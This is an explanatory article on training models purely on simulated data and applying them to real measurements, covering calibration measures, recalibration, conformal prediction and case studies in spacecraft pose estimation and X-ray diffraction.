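# Zero-shot transfer from synthetic data to real measurements, and what happens to calibration

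## What do zero-shot transfer and calibration mean?

Zero-shot transfer from synthetic data means training a machine-learning model entirely on simulated data and then applying it, with no further training, to measurements from real instruments. Engineers and scientists use it when a simulation can generate any number of examples with the correct answers attached, but few or no such examples are available from real measurements. Many of these models also return a probability with each answer. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match the share of answers that are correct. A model can still answer mostly correctly on real data while its probabilities become badly wrong.

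A servicing spacecraft that approaches a dead satellite needs to know the satellite's pose, meaning its position and orientation relative to the camera. A neural network can estimate the pose from one image, but training it takes tens of thousands of images labeled with the pose. Dolgov (2026) notes in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* that such images rarely exist for a given satellite in flight. The usual substitute is images rendered from a 3D model of the satellite. Whoever runs the rendering program chooses the pose, so every image comes labeled.

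SPEED+, a public benchmark for this problem, contains about 60,000 rendered images of a satellite called Tango and 9,531 real photographs of a physical mockup. Some of the photographs show the mockup under diffuse light, like sunlight reflected off the Earth, and the rest show it under a lamp that imitates direct sun. The renderer shades foil and metal with a quick empirical formula that does not match how real foil looks under the lamp. Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026) point out in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* that a wrong pose may lead to an unsafe manoeuvre, so each estimate needs a reliable measure of its uncertainty.

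### Simulator, real measurement, zero-shot

The terms in this example also apply to other fields. A *simulator* is any program that generates training inputs and their labels, for example by tracing light, solving the equations of a physical process or filling in artificial tables. Its output is called synthetic or simulated data. A *real measurement* is an input that a physical instrument or sensor recorded. *Zero-shot transfer* means using a model on real measurements without updating its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) on any of them. The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between the simulated and real joint distributions of inputs and labels. The term also refers to the loss of performance that this difference causes.

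Fine-tuning and unsupervised domain adaptation both train on real data, so neither is zero-shot transfer. Fine-tuning continues training on labelled real measurements. *Bridging the Synthetic-Real Gap* (2025) does something similar for spacecraft, training a network jointly on synthetic images and a limited number of labelled real ones. Unsupervised domain adaptation uses unlabelled real measurements. One common form is self-training, as in *Spacecraft Pose Estimation Based on Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022), where the network's own estimates on real photographs become provisional labels for further training.

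The robotics paper *Function-Preserving Data Generation for Zero-Shot Real-to-Sim-to-Real Manipulation* (2026) defines zero-shot transfer strictly, as training only on simulated data and then deploying without fine-tuning. The boundary is not always clear, though. Dolgov's pose network starts from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs. Those photographs are real, but none is a measurement of the task, so starting from them does not disqualify a model.

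Church and Nikolian (2026) present a subtler case in *Vision Foundation Models with Synthetic-Only Training for Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation*. They trained only on SPEED+ renders, but the benchmark has no real images set aside for choosing settings, so they followed earlier work and compared settings on the real test photographs. As a check, they also chose settings on half of the frames and scored the other half. The model counts as zero-shot because no weight changed in response to a real image. However, the real labels still had some influence on the final system, and a user without labelled photographs could not have repeated the procedure.

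### What calibration requires

The word "calibration" has other uses in the same literature. *Physical AI* (2026) uses it for adjusting simulators until they agree with recorded data. *SynCalib* (2026), which also evaluates its networks by zero-shot inference on real data, uses it for the relative position and angle of a laser scanner and a camera. From here on, calibration refers only to the reliability of probabilities.

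For a classifier, a model that picks one label from a list, *confidence* is the probability it assigns to its own pick. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition. Write $Y$ for the true label, $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted label and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. The model is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

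If a model is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 should be right. Calibration is defined only for groups of predictions, not for a single one. The idea comes from weather forecasting, and *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) recounts how forecasters explain it. A dry day after an 80% forecast of rain does not make the forecast wrong, and checking it requires counting the wet days over a long run of days with that forecast.

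Calibration also depends on the data distribution. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, define a predictor as calibrated under a particular joint distribution of inputs and labels. This detail matters most for a model trained on simulated data, because the model can satisfy the definition exactly on simulated inputs and fail it on real ones. A claim that the model is calibrated is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which inputs were used.

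The definition above covers only the top label. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) describes stricter versions. Class-wise calibration requires the probabilities for each class to be right separately, and full multiclass calibration requires the whole list of probabilities to be right at once. These matter when missing an unlikely label would have serious consequences. Top-label calibration is the most common in practice, and "calibration" below refers to it unless stated otherwise.

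A calibrated probability can be used directly to make a decision. If acting on a false alarm is four times as bad as ignoring a true one, the best rule is to act only when the probability exceeds 4/(4+1) = 0.8. If the probabilities are miscalibrated, that threshold is wrong.

### Measuring it

A *reliability diagram* shows how well a model is calibrated. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. If predictions are perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. Silva Filho and colleagues illustrate this with rain forecasts from 1920. In the bin of forecasts between 40% and 49%, it rained on 8 of 15 occasions, or 53%, so that point lies above the diagonal.

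*Expected calibration error* (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\,\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, and $n$ is the total number. For example, a model might make 100 predictions, 60 at confidence 0.9 and 40 at confidence 0.6.

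| Confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weight | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The model is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, and the absolute value keeps the two errors from cancelling.

ECE is easy to read but also easy to misread, because its value depends on how the predictions are binned. If all 100 predictions go into one bin, the average confidence is 0.78 and the accuracy is 0.74, so the ECE falls to 0.04 although the model hasn't changed. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) adds that with few predictions per bin the estimate comes out too high, because chance alone moves each bin's accuracy away from its average confidence. ECE can also jump after a change in confidence too small to notice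 in use. A model that assigns 0.5 to everything and is right half the time has an ECE of zero. If the confidence of its correct predictions rises to 0.501, that of its wrong ones falls to 0.499, and a bin boundary lies at 0.5, the ECE rises to about 0.5. Gopalan and Hu list robustness to such small changes among the properties a good measure should have, and ECE lacks it.

For these reasons careful studies report a *proper scoring rule* alongside it. Such a rule scores each prediction separately, without bins, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probabilities. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the probabilities and what happened:

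$$\text{Brier} = \sum_{k} (p_k - y_k)^2$$

averaged over predictions, where $p_k$ is the probability of label $k$ and $y_k$ is 1 for the true label and 0 for the others. In this form it runs from 0 (perfect) to 2; many authors halve it. *Log loss*, also called negative log-likelihood or cross-entropy, is $-\log p$ for the probability $p$ that the model gave to the true label, again averaged. It punishes confident mistakes without limit: a probability of zero on the true label costs an infinite amount.

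The Brier score and log loss can both be applied to the 100 predictions in the table by scoring the yes-or-no question "was the prediction right?". The halved Brier score is 0.194, the sum of what Silva Filho and colleagues call calibration loss and refinement loss. The calibration loss is 0.6 × 0.10² + 0.4 × 0.05² = 0.007. The refinement loss, 0.187, is what would remain after correcting the two confidences to 0.80 and 0.65, and it reflects how poorly the model separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Log loss is 0.59, and the twelve mistakes made at confidence 0.9 account for nearly half of it.

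No single number shows both whether a model is calibrated and whether its predictions are useful. If 10% of machine parts are faulty, a model that gives every part a 0.1 probability of being faulty is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help an inspector decide which parts to pull. Gopalan and Hu make the point more generally, noting that always predicting the average label satisfies the definition of calibration. A model can also be accurate but badly calibrated. If a reasonably accurate classifier's raw scores are multiplied by ten before they are converted to probabilities, the highest score stays highest, so its answers and accuracy don't change, but nearly every confidence ends up close to 1.

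When a model predicts a quantity, such as a distance or a concentration, it can express its uncertainty as an interval. *Coverage* is the share of cases in which the interval contains the true value, and 90% intervals should have 90% coverage. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the narrowness of predictions *sharpness*, and notes that an interval wide enough to include almost any value is nearly useless, however often it contains the true one.

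All of these measures are averages, so they can hide errors within subgroups. Gopalan and Hu give the example of a disease predictor that is calibrated for the population but wrong for patients with a particular medical history. Similarly, a model tested on photographs of a satellite could be overconfident under glare and underconfident in soft light, and the two errors could offset each other to give a good overall figure.

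### Recalibration

A model that gives good answers but bad probabilities doesn't need to be retrained. *Recalibration* adjusts the probabilities without changing the model's weights, using held-out data, which are labelled examples not used in training.

*Temperature scaling*, which Guo and colleagues proposed for neural networks, does this with one number. A classifier first computes a raw score $z_k$ for each label (a *logit*), and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same positive number $T$ first:

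$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With raw scores of 4, 2 and 1, the ordinary softmax ($T = 1$) gives the first label a probability of 0.84. With $T = 2$, this drops to 0.63. A larger $T$ makes the probabilities more equal, and a $T$ below 1 makes them more extreme. The order of the labels never changes, so accuracy stays the same.

To fit $T$, one runs the trained model on the held-out examples, keeps the raw scores, and searches for the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss against the true labels. The search is quick because $T$ is a single number and the loss, as a function of $1/T$, has no local minima other than the global one. At the solution, the average raw score of the true labels equals the average expected under the adjusted probabilities. In an overconfident model, the true labels score lower than expected, and raising $T$ closes the difference. The method needs unrounded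 scores. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* notes that no temperature will change an output already rounded to 1.00 for one label and 0.00 for the rest.

Two older methods are more flexible. *Platt scaling*, for yes-or-no problems, fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and replaces the probability with $\sigma(az + b)$, where $z$ is the raw score and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function. *Isotonic regression* fits a step function that can take any shape as long as it never decreases.

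Suppose the 100 predictions in the table came from a detector that answered "yes" every time. A correct repair would lower 0.9 to 0.80 and raise 0.6 to 0.65. Temperature scaling cannot do that, because one $T$ moves both numbers towards 0.5 or both away from it. Platt scaling can, with $a$ about 0.43 and $b$ about 0.45, and so can isotonic regression, with a two-step staircase. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes isotonic regression as more powerful but also more prone to overfitting, so with few held-out examples the staircase tends to fit their random variation.

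All three methods assume that the held-out examples come from the same distribution as the inputs the model will later receive. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) stress in *DA-Cal*, a paper on labelling image pixels, that this rules out the ordinary procedure when the target data have no labels. Someone with only a simulator can hold out simulated examples, and the resulting $T$ is then the right one for simulated inputs.

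### Split conformal prediction

Recalibration improves probabilities without promising anything about them. *Conformal prediction* starts from the coverage one wants and sizes the prediction sets to reach it. The version in common use is split conformal prediction, so called because it keeps the held-out data separate from the training data. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, present it as a short recipe. For a model that estimates, say, a temperature from an infrared reading, and a target coverage of 90%, it goes like this:

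1. Take 99 held-out readings with known temperatures and run the trained model on them.
2. Record the size of each error, ignoring its sign.
3. Sort the 99 errors and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 1.7 degrees.
4. For every new reading, report the model's estimate plus or minus 1.7 degrees.

The general rule, for $n$ held-out errors and a permitted miss rate $\alpha$, is to take the error in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. Here the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90.

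This works because, if the new case is of the same kind as the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors. The new error is within 1.7 degrees exactly when it is among the 90 smallest, which has a 90% chance. This holds regardless of how the model works or how accurate it is. A poor model makes large errors on the held-out data, so its intervals are wide. In general, if no two errors tie, the coverage is between $1-\alpha$ and $1-\alpha + 1/(n+1)$, so with 99 held-out cases it is at most 91% here.

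The recipe works not only with plain errors but with any score that grows as a candidate answer fits the model's output less well. For a classifier, Angelopoulos and Bates use one minus the probability of the true label, and the prediction becomes a set of labels instead of an interval. If a model also estimates its uncertainty for each input, dividing each error by that estimate before sorting makes the intervals wider on inputs with higher estimated uncertainty. The guarantee still holds with a bad score, but the sets become large and uninformative.

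The guarantee has two limits. It is *marginal*, meaning that it holds on average over all cases, so intervals that cover 99% of easy cases and 81% of an equal number of hard ones meet a 90% target. The counting argument also requires old and new cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. Simulated held-out cases and real new ones generally do not meet this condition.

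### Three kinds of shift

Temperature scaling and conformal prediction both lean on the held-out data resembling the data in use. When the two differ, it helps to ask which part of the joint distribution has moved. One can write that distribution in two ways, as the frequency of inputs times the relation of label to input, or as the frequency of labels times the inputs that belong to each label:

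$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$$

*Covariate shift* changes $p(x)$ but not $p(y \mid x)$. For example, a model might estimate soil moisture from the strength of a radar echo and the angle of the beam. The simulator draws angles evenly between 20 and 60 degrees, while the satellite mostly uses an angle of 30 degrees. The distribution of inputs changes, but a given echo at a given angle still indicates the same moisture.

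*Label shift* changes $p(y)$ but not $p(x \mid y)$. Suppose a simulator produces spectra of two minerals in equal numbers, but one mineral is four times as common as the other at the real site. Each mineral's spectra look the same as in the simulation. If a spectrum had a 0.5 probability of being the common mineral in the simulation, the correct probability at the site is 0.8. This correction is simple arithmetic if the new frequencies are known.

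*Conditional shift* is a change in the relation between input and label that isn't caused by a change in label frequencies. For example, a pressure sensor might read 2% high, an effect the simulator leaves out. The same reading then corresponds to a lower pressure than in the simulation, and this may not be detectable from the readings alone.

The gap between synthetic and real data seldom involves only one kind of shift. Dolgov reports that the renders and photographs in SPEED+ have matching distances and poses and differ only in appearance, so label shift is not the problem. Much of the difference is an awkward kind of covariate shift. Mirror-like highlights, hard shadow edges and saturated pixels hardly occur in the renders, so photographs full of them may lie outside the simulator's *support*, the region of inputs to which it gives non-zero probability. Where glare also removes the detail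 that distinguishes two poses, the relation between pose and image has probably changed too.

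## What does the problem look like in one laboratory?

Powder X-ray diffraction is the routine way to identify the crystalline compounds in a solid. Laboratories now record diffraction patterns much faster than experts can interpret them, so researchers have tried using neural networks to interpret them. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and narrowing the simulation-to-real gap in powder X-ray diffraction*, built a system that takes a measured pattern, identifies the compound and predicts its energy. They tested several of its steps on both simulated and measured data, and also checked its error bars.

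### From crystal to pattern

The sample is a powder of tiny crystals, ideally pointing in every direction. An X-ray beam of wavelength $\lambda$ hits it, and a detector records the intensity at each angle. The atoms in a crystal lie in evenly spaced parallel planes, and the waves that neighbouring planes reflect reinforce each other only at an angle $\theta$ that satisfies Bragg's law,

$$\lambda = 2d\sin\theta,$$

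where $d$ is the distance between planes. A crystal has many sets of planes with different spacings, so the pattern is a row of sharp peaks, which crystallographers plot against $2\theta$. The peak positions depend on the size and shape of the unit cell, the box of atoms that repeats through the crystal. The peak heights depend on which atoms sit where in the box.

A simulator starts from a known structure, often one from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystal structures. It calculates the position of each diffraction line from Bragg's law and the line's height from the atoms in the structure, then widens the line into a peak. For example, silicon has planes of atoms 3.136 ångströms apart, and the usual copper X-rays have a wavelength of 1.5418 ångströms, so one of its peaks falls at 28.5°. As with the satellite renders, every simulated pattern comes labelled, while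 labelled measurements are scarce. *InformedXRD* (Friedman, Baggett and colleagues, 2026) notes that nearly every study in the field trains on simulated patterns and keeps the measured ones for testing.

Real patterns also contain background, noise and peaks from impurities. Crystals shaped like plates or needles tend to lie flat instead of pointing in random directions. This alignment, called preferred orientation, makes some peaks too strong and others too weak.

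### Accuracy on measured patterns

Wang and colleagues trained a small neural network to sort patterns into the seven crystal systems, the broad symmetry classes that run from cubic to triclinic. The training patterns came from 2,401 Materials Project structures, split about evenly among the systems, and were randomly distorted to imitate an experiment. The network correctly classified 44.1% of clean simulated patterns from 399 other structures, but only 27.5% of 400 measured patterns from RRUFF, a public collection of mineral data.

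Both accuracies are low. Guessing among seven equally common classes would score 14%, and larger networks exceed 90% for the most common systems on their own simulated tests. The 27.5% is less impressive than the 14% baseline suggests, because minerals are unevenly distributed across the seven systems. On another set of 251 RRUFF patterns, always naming the most common system would have scored 32.7%. The simulated test set was balanced and the measured one was not, so some of the 17-point drop may come from label shift rather than from differences in how the patterns look.

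Friedman and colleagues found how easily class frequencies can make a model look better than it is. They examined a network that Baggett, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Is Not All You Need for Diffraction*, had trained on simulated patterns to recognise 99 finer symmetry classes. The true class was among the network's top five candidates for 142 of 325 measured patterns. A fixed list of the five most common classes in that test set also included the true class 142 times. The network did get a little information from the patterns, since its score fell by 2.2 percentage points when the team shuffled the labels.

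Wang and colleagues nearly doubled the network's accuracy by fine-tuning it on real data, though it still got about half the patterns wrong. They continued training on 584 measured patterns, mixed half and half with simulated ones, and used another 146 measured patterns to choose which version of the network to keep. Accuracy rose from 26.5% to 49.8% on a separate test set of 313 patterns, and was 49.4% on the 251 patterns mentioned above, which they had set aside beforehand. Retraining on simulated patterns with balanced classes had left accuracy at 25.9%. The fine-tuned network is no longer a zero-shot model.

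Chemists who work out the structure of organic molecules from spectra have seen a more severe version of this problem. *Hypothesis-and-Refinement Learning of Organic Structures from Multimodal Spectroscopic Data* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model found the exact molecule in 93.8% of simulated cases. On experimental spectra, a version trained only on simulations found it in 0.1% of cases, and fine-tuning on 10,000 experimental examples raised that to 30.3%. Only the 0.1% and 30.3% figures are directly comparable, because the experimental test involved larger molecules and fewer kinds of spectra than the simulated one.

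Simulation-only training can do better than this. Ma, Shermer and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap in MRS Quantification*, measured brain chemicals in 144 magnetic resonance spectra of solutions and gels with known concentrations. Their networks were nearly perfect in simulation but did far worse on these spectra. The best network still had an average error of 0.161 for the neurotransmitter GABA, on a relative scale, compared with 0.220 for the standard fitting program. Varying the peak widths in the simulated training data lowered the network's error to 0.151.

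### Noise or shifted peaks?

To find out what was wrong with the simulated patterns, Wang and colleagues turned from the classifier to the step that identifies the compound. This step simulates a pattern for each candidate structure and correlates it with the measured pattern. Identical shapes score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. A good match in simulation scores about 0.9, but the best candidate's median score was 0.146 for 306 measured patterns from opXRD, an open collection from several laboratories.

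One possible cause is that a measurement adds noise and background to an otherwise correct pattern. If so, a program that removes them should restore the match. The team trained such a denoiser on pairs of clean and degraded simulated patterns. The degraded ones had humps in the background, broader peaks, altered peak heights, stray peaks and random noise. On simulated patterns, the denoiser raised the correlation from between 0.55 and 0.60 to about 0.89. On 25 of the cleaner measured patterns, the median correlation went from 0.318 to 0.315, and the match got worse in 16 of them.

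The other possible cause is that the peaks are slightly out of place. Without denoising, the team slid each of the same 25 patterns by up to half a degree against its candidate and kept the best position. The median rose from 0.318 to 0.504, and 22 of the 25 improved.

Such a small shift matters because the peaks are narrow. The simulated ones are 0.15° wide at half their height. The median shift the team found for candidates made of the right elements was 0.14°, and two otherwise identical patterns with peaks that narrow would correlate at roughly 0.3 or lower if they were offset by that much. One ordinary cause of such shifts is that the Materials Project calculates its unit cells with density functional theory, an approximate quantum-mechanical method, so they do not match real cells exactly. A cell 1% too large would move the silicon peak at 28.5° by 0.29°. A sample that sits slightly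 too high or too low in the instrument also moves peaks.

Wang and colleagues call the gap structural rather than additive because even perfect cleaning would not move a displaced peak back to its correct position. None of the degradations in the denoiser's training data moved a peak, so its success in simulation only showed that it could undo the kinds of faults simulated in that data.

The comparison favours sliding a little. Picking the best of 51 positions can never lower a correlation, whereas denoising can, so the search would raise even a wrong candidate's correlation somewhat. The experiment also tested matching, not the classifier, whose training patterns already came from cells of many sizes. Nobody has shown that shifted peaks caused the classifier's drop to 27.5%.

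Much of the gap remains after the correction. On all 306 patterns, sliding by up to one degree raised the median from 0.146 to 0.385, about a third of the way to 0.9. Wang and colleagues attribute the rest to wrong peak heights and to shifts that differ from peak to peak, but they infer this mostly by ruling out other causes. Their example of uneven shifts is a measured pattern of antimony oxide in which individual peaks were off by up to 0.4° but the average shift was about zero, so sliding the whole pattern could not fix it. Letting the shift vary smoothly with angle helped only slightly, raising the median from 0.354 to 0.377.

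There is some outside evidence on peak heights, but it is mixed. When Baggett and colleagues added preferred orientation to their simulator, the share of the 325 measured patterns that their network classified correctly rose from 9.5% to 13.5%, but the share with the right class in the top five fell from 43.1% to 40.9%.

### Error bars that were too narrow

In its last steps, the system refines the chosen structure, adjusting the unit cell until the peaks fit the measurement. It then predicts the formation energy, which is the compound's energy relative to that of its pure elements. An implausible value suggests that the structure may be wrong. The prediction comes from CHGNet, an existing neural network that takes a crystal structure as input. CHGNet is separate from the pattern classifier, so its error bars are not a direct measure of the classifier's confidence.

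Wang and colleagues set the error bars using split conformal prediction. They ran CHGNet on 118 Materials Project structures with known calculated energies, and the errors gave an interval of ±89.8 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom for 90% coverage. When they applied this interval to 97 structures refined from measured patterns, it contained the reference energy in 53 cases (54.6%). These reference energies were also calculated, not measured, so the measurement affected only the structure given to CHGNet.

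Most of that drop in coverage came from earlier steps. The 97 structures included failed refinements and cases where refinement had changed the crystal's symmetry. The interval covered 50 of the 64 structures that passed the system's checks (78.1%), but only 3 of the other 33. A conformal interval sized on clean structures doesn't account for structures that are wrong. But coverage was well below 90% even among structures that passed the checks, so the intervals were too narrow for those as well. One likely reason is that refinement stretches the cell to fit the measurement without re-optimising the atoms inside it, whereas the 118 calibration structures were all in their calculated lowest-energy shape.

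The team then recalibrated on real data, using 49 of the 64 structures because the other 15 were in the held-out set. The interval grew to ±154.6 meV per atom, 1.7 times its previous width.

| Structures from measured patterns | Number | Coverage, interval sized on simulated anchors | Coverage, interval sized on real structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All refined structures | 97 | 54.6% | – |
| Those that passed the checks | 64 | 78.1% | – |
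| Recalibration set, leave-one-out | 49 | – | 91.8% |
| Held-out set | 127 | 81.1% | 95.3% |

Part of the increase from 54.6% to 91.8% in the table comes from filtering. The 49 structures all passed the checks, so 78.1% is the fairer starting point.

The 91.8% is also no evidence of how well the intervals would cover new measurements. In a leave-one-out test, each structure is treated in turn as the new case, and its interval is set from the errors on the other 48. For 90% coverage, the rule from the previous section uses the 45th smallest of those 48 errors. The structures with the 45 smallest errors therefore always fall inside their intervals and the four with the largest always fall outside, which gives 45 out of 49, or 91.8%. Any 49 errors without ties would give the same figure, however large they were, so the test confirms only that the procedure was carried out correctly.

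On the 127 held-out structures, the interval sized on simulated anchors covered 81.1%, which is too far below the 90% target to be explained by chance. The recalibrated interval covered 95.3%, so recalibration fixed the undercoverage but overshot the target. The errors in the recalibration set happened to be larger than those in the held-out set, and 49 errors are too few to size a 90% interval precisely. The 127 structures are also a selected group, because the system never produced a refined structure for the other half of the 254 measured patterns, and those patterns got no interval.

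### The classifier's own confidence

Baggett and colleagues measured the confidence of a diffraction classifier. On the 325 measured patterns, one version of their network was right only 2.2% of the time, with an ECE of 0.457. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 48%. Its log loss was 6.58, worse than the 4.60 it would have scored by giving all 99 classes equal probability.

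They then divided the raw scores by a temperature of 5 and added a term for how common each class is. The ECE fell to 0.049 and the log loss to 3.70. Accuracy rose to 9.5%. Temperature scaling alone can't change accuracy because it keeps the classes in the same order, but it brought the scores close enough together for the added term to change that order. If the team chose the temperature using these same patterns, the improvement would be smaller on new ones. The network is still wrong about nine times out of ten, but its confidence now mostly matches its low accuracy.

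A network's confidence can also be useful for ranking its predictions when nobody has checked whether that confidence matches its accuracy. *Neural Network-based Classification of Crystal Symmetries from X-Ray Diffraction Patterns* (Vecsei, Choo and colleagues, 2018) describes a network trained on calculated patterns that identified the space group, a detailed symmetry class, for about 54% of experimental ones. Leaving out the half of the patterns with the lowest confidence raised accuracy to 82% on the rest. The network would have been right on only about 26% of the patterns left out.

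## Why does confidence go wrong on real data?

A diffraction network that is right 2.2% of the time on real data, with an average confidence near 48%, may still have trained as intended. Classifiers usually learn their probabilities by minimising log loss on simulated examples, so at best those probabilities are correct for data from the simulator.

### What log loss aims at

Suppose a simulator produces a certain pattern many times, 70% of the time from compound A and 30% of the time from compound B. If a model gives A the probability $q$ for this pattern, its average log loss there is

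$$-0.7\log q - 0.3\log(1-q).$$

The loss is 0.69 at $q = 0.5$, 0.76 at $q = 0.9$, and lowest, at 0.61, when $q = 0.7$. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so the same holds for every input and any number of labels: the best probability to state is the simulator's own. Bayes' rule gives this probability as

$$p_{\text{sim}}(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{sim}}(x \mid y)\,p_{\text{sim}}(y)}{p_{\text{sim}}(x)}.$$

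The confidence of a model trained on synthetic data depends on how the simulator turns labels into measurements and how often it generates each label. If either is unrealistic, even a perfectly trained model can report wrong probabilities on real data.

*Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem for networks that turn a measurement into a posterior, a probability distribution over an unknown quantity. Ideally, researchers would average the training loss over real measurements. They rarely have enough of them, and the correct posterior for each is unknown, so they average over simulated measurements instead. Training can then converge perfectly and still produce wrong posteriors for real measurements.

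### Splitting the error

For an input $x$, let $q(x)$ be the model's confidence in its answer. Let $s(x)$ be the probability that this answer is right in the simulator, and $r(x)$ the probability that it is right in reality. Among real inputs with confidence $c$, the gap between accuracy and confidence is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[r - q \mid q = c] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[r - s \mid q = c] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[s - q \mid q = c].$$

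The $r - s$ term is the simulator's error, which further training on the same simulator cannot remove. The $s - q$ term is the model's error in approximating the simulator. It can go unnoticed in simulated tests for two reasons. The model may be wrong on inputs that the simulator produces too rarely to affect the simulated average much. It may also be too confident on some common inputs and not confident enough on others, so the errors cancel in simulation but not in the real mix of inputs.

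Schmitt and colleagues isolated the network's error in an experiment on reaction times in psychology. They compared the network's posteriors with those from Markov chain Monte Carlo, a slower method that computes the posterior afresh for each dataset. Both methods used the same assumptions about how people respond. The posteriors were very similar on data that fitted those assumptions, but differed considerably when the data included occasional slow responses from mind wandering, which the assumptions left out. Both methods were using the same wrong model of the data, so the difference between them came from the network.

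*BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a software library for such networks, warns that in this situation the output may not correspond to any coherent Bayesian update. In *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference*, Rosso and Mayo (2025) also say that networks trained once and reused on every new measurement are especially prone to miscalibrated or overconfident posteriors.

The split doesn't apply to inputs that the simulator never produces, because $s(x)$ has no definite value there, and so neither do the two terms. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows formally that the usual measure of a change in the input–label relation is ill-defined when the two supports don't match.

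### Three simulators that are slightly wrong

Even a model that has learned the simulator perfectly can be badly calibrated on real data. Suppose each reading from an instrument is the true quantity $\theta$ plus normally distributed noise. The simulator draws $\theta$ uniformly from a wide range and adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, so the model's 90% interval is the reading plus or minus $1.645\sigma$.

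The real noise has a standard deviation of $2\sigma$, twice that of the synthetic noise. The 90% interval contains the true value only when the noise is smaller than $1.645\sigma$ in size, which is 0.82 real standard deviations, so its actual coverage is about 59%.

**The instrument reads too high by $\sigma$.** The interval now contains the true value only if the noise lies between $-2.645\sigma$ and $0.645\sigma$, which happens about 74% of the time.

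More data reduce coverage when the fault is an offset, even though the offset looks like the milder fault. When the model averages nine readings, its interval shrinks to a third of the width but the offset stays the same, so coverage falls to about 9%. With doubled noise, coverage stays at 59% however many readings the model averages. Kelly, Warne and colleagues (2025) describe the general pattern in *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification*. When no setting of a simulator is correct, more data make the posterior concentrate on the setting whose output is statistically closest to the real data, and that setting may not be meaningful.

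The offset is also harder to notice than doubled noise, which would show up as extra scatter in repeated readings. O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025), in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, call a simulator misspecified if no setting reproduces the real distribution of data. By that definition, the simulator without the offset is not misspecified, because raising $\theta$ by $\sigma$ reproduces the faulty readings exactly.

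**A class is rarer in the real data.** Suppose a class makes up half of the simulated data but a tenth of the real data, and the model gives it a probability of 0.8 for some input, or odds of 4 to 1. The odds were even in the simulator before seeing the input, so the input must be four times as likely under this class as under the alternatives. In the real data, the odds before seeing the input are 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 4 gives 4 to 9, a probability of $4/13$, or about 0.31.

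If there are only two classes, the same mismatch in class frequency that makes the model overconfident about the rare class also makes it underconfident about the common one. When the model gives the common class a probability of 0.8, the correct probability is about 0.97.

Measured coverage can be nearly as low as in the offset example with nine readings. In Dolgov's satellite study, regions sized for 90% coverage on renders covered only 9–15% of rotation errors on photographs taken under the direct lamp.

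### Right only on average

Now suppose the only fault is pure covariate shift, so the mix of inputs differs but $r(x) = s(x)$ everywhere. If the model is also exact at every input, then $q(x) = r(x)$, and among real inputs with confidence $c$ the accuracy is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[r(X) \mid q(X) = c] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[q(X) \mid q(X) = c] = c.$$

The proof doesn't depend on the distribution of inputs, so the model stays calibrated under any distribution, provided it is still exact on every input that occurs.

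Ordinary calibration is weaker, because it only requires a score to be right on average across the people who receive it. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a calibrated classifier that assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a group of people. Everyone in one part of the group has cancer, compared with only 20% in the other, so the two parts must be equally large for the average to be 60%. If the risk within each part stays the same at a new clinic, but nine out of ten people given that score belong to the low-risk part, only 28% of the people given that score will have cancer.

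Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the error from lumping such people together *grouping loss*, which is part of the refinement loss in the Brier score. In the original group, grouping loss accounts for 0.16 of the 0.24 refinement loss. The other 0.08 comes from the low-risk part, where the outcome is uncertain even if we know the exact probability of 0.2.

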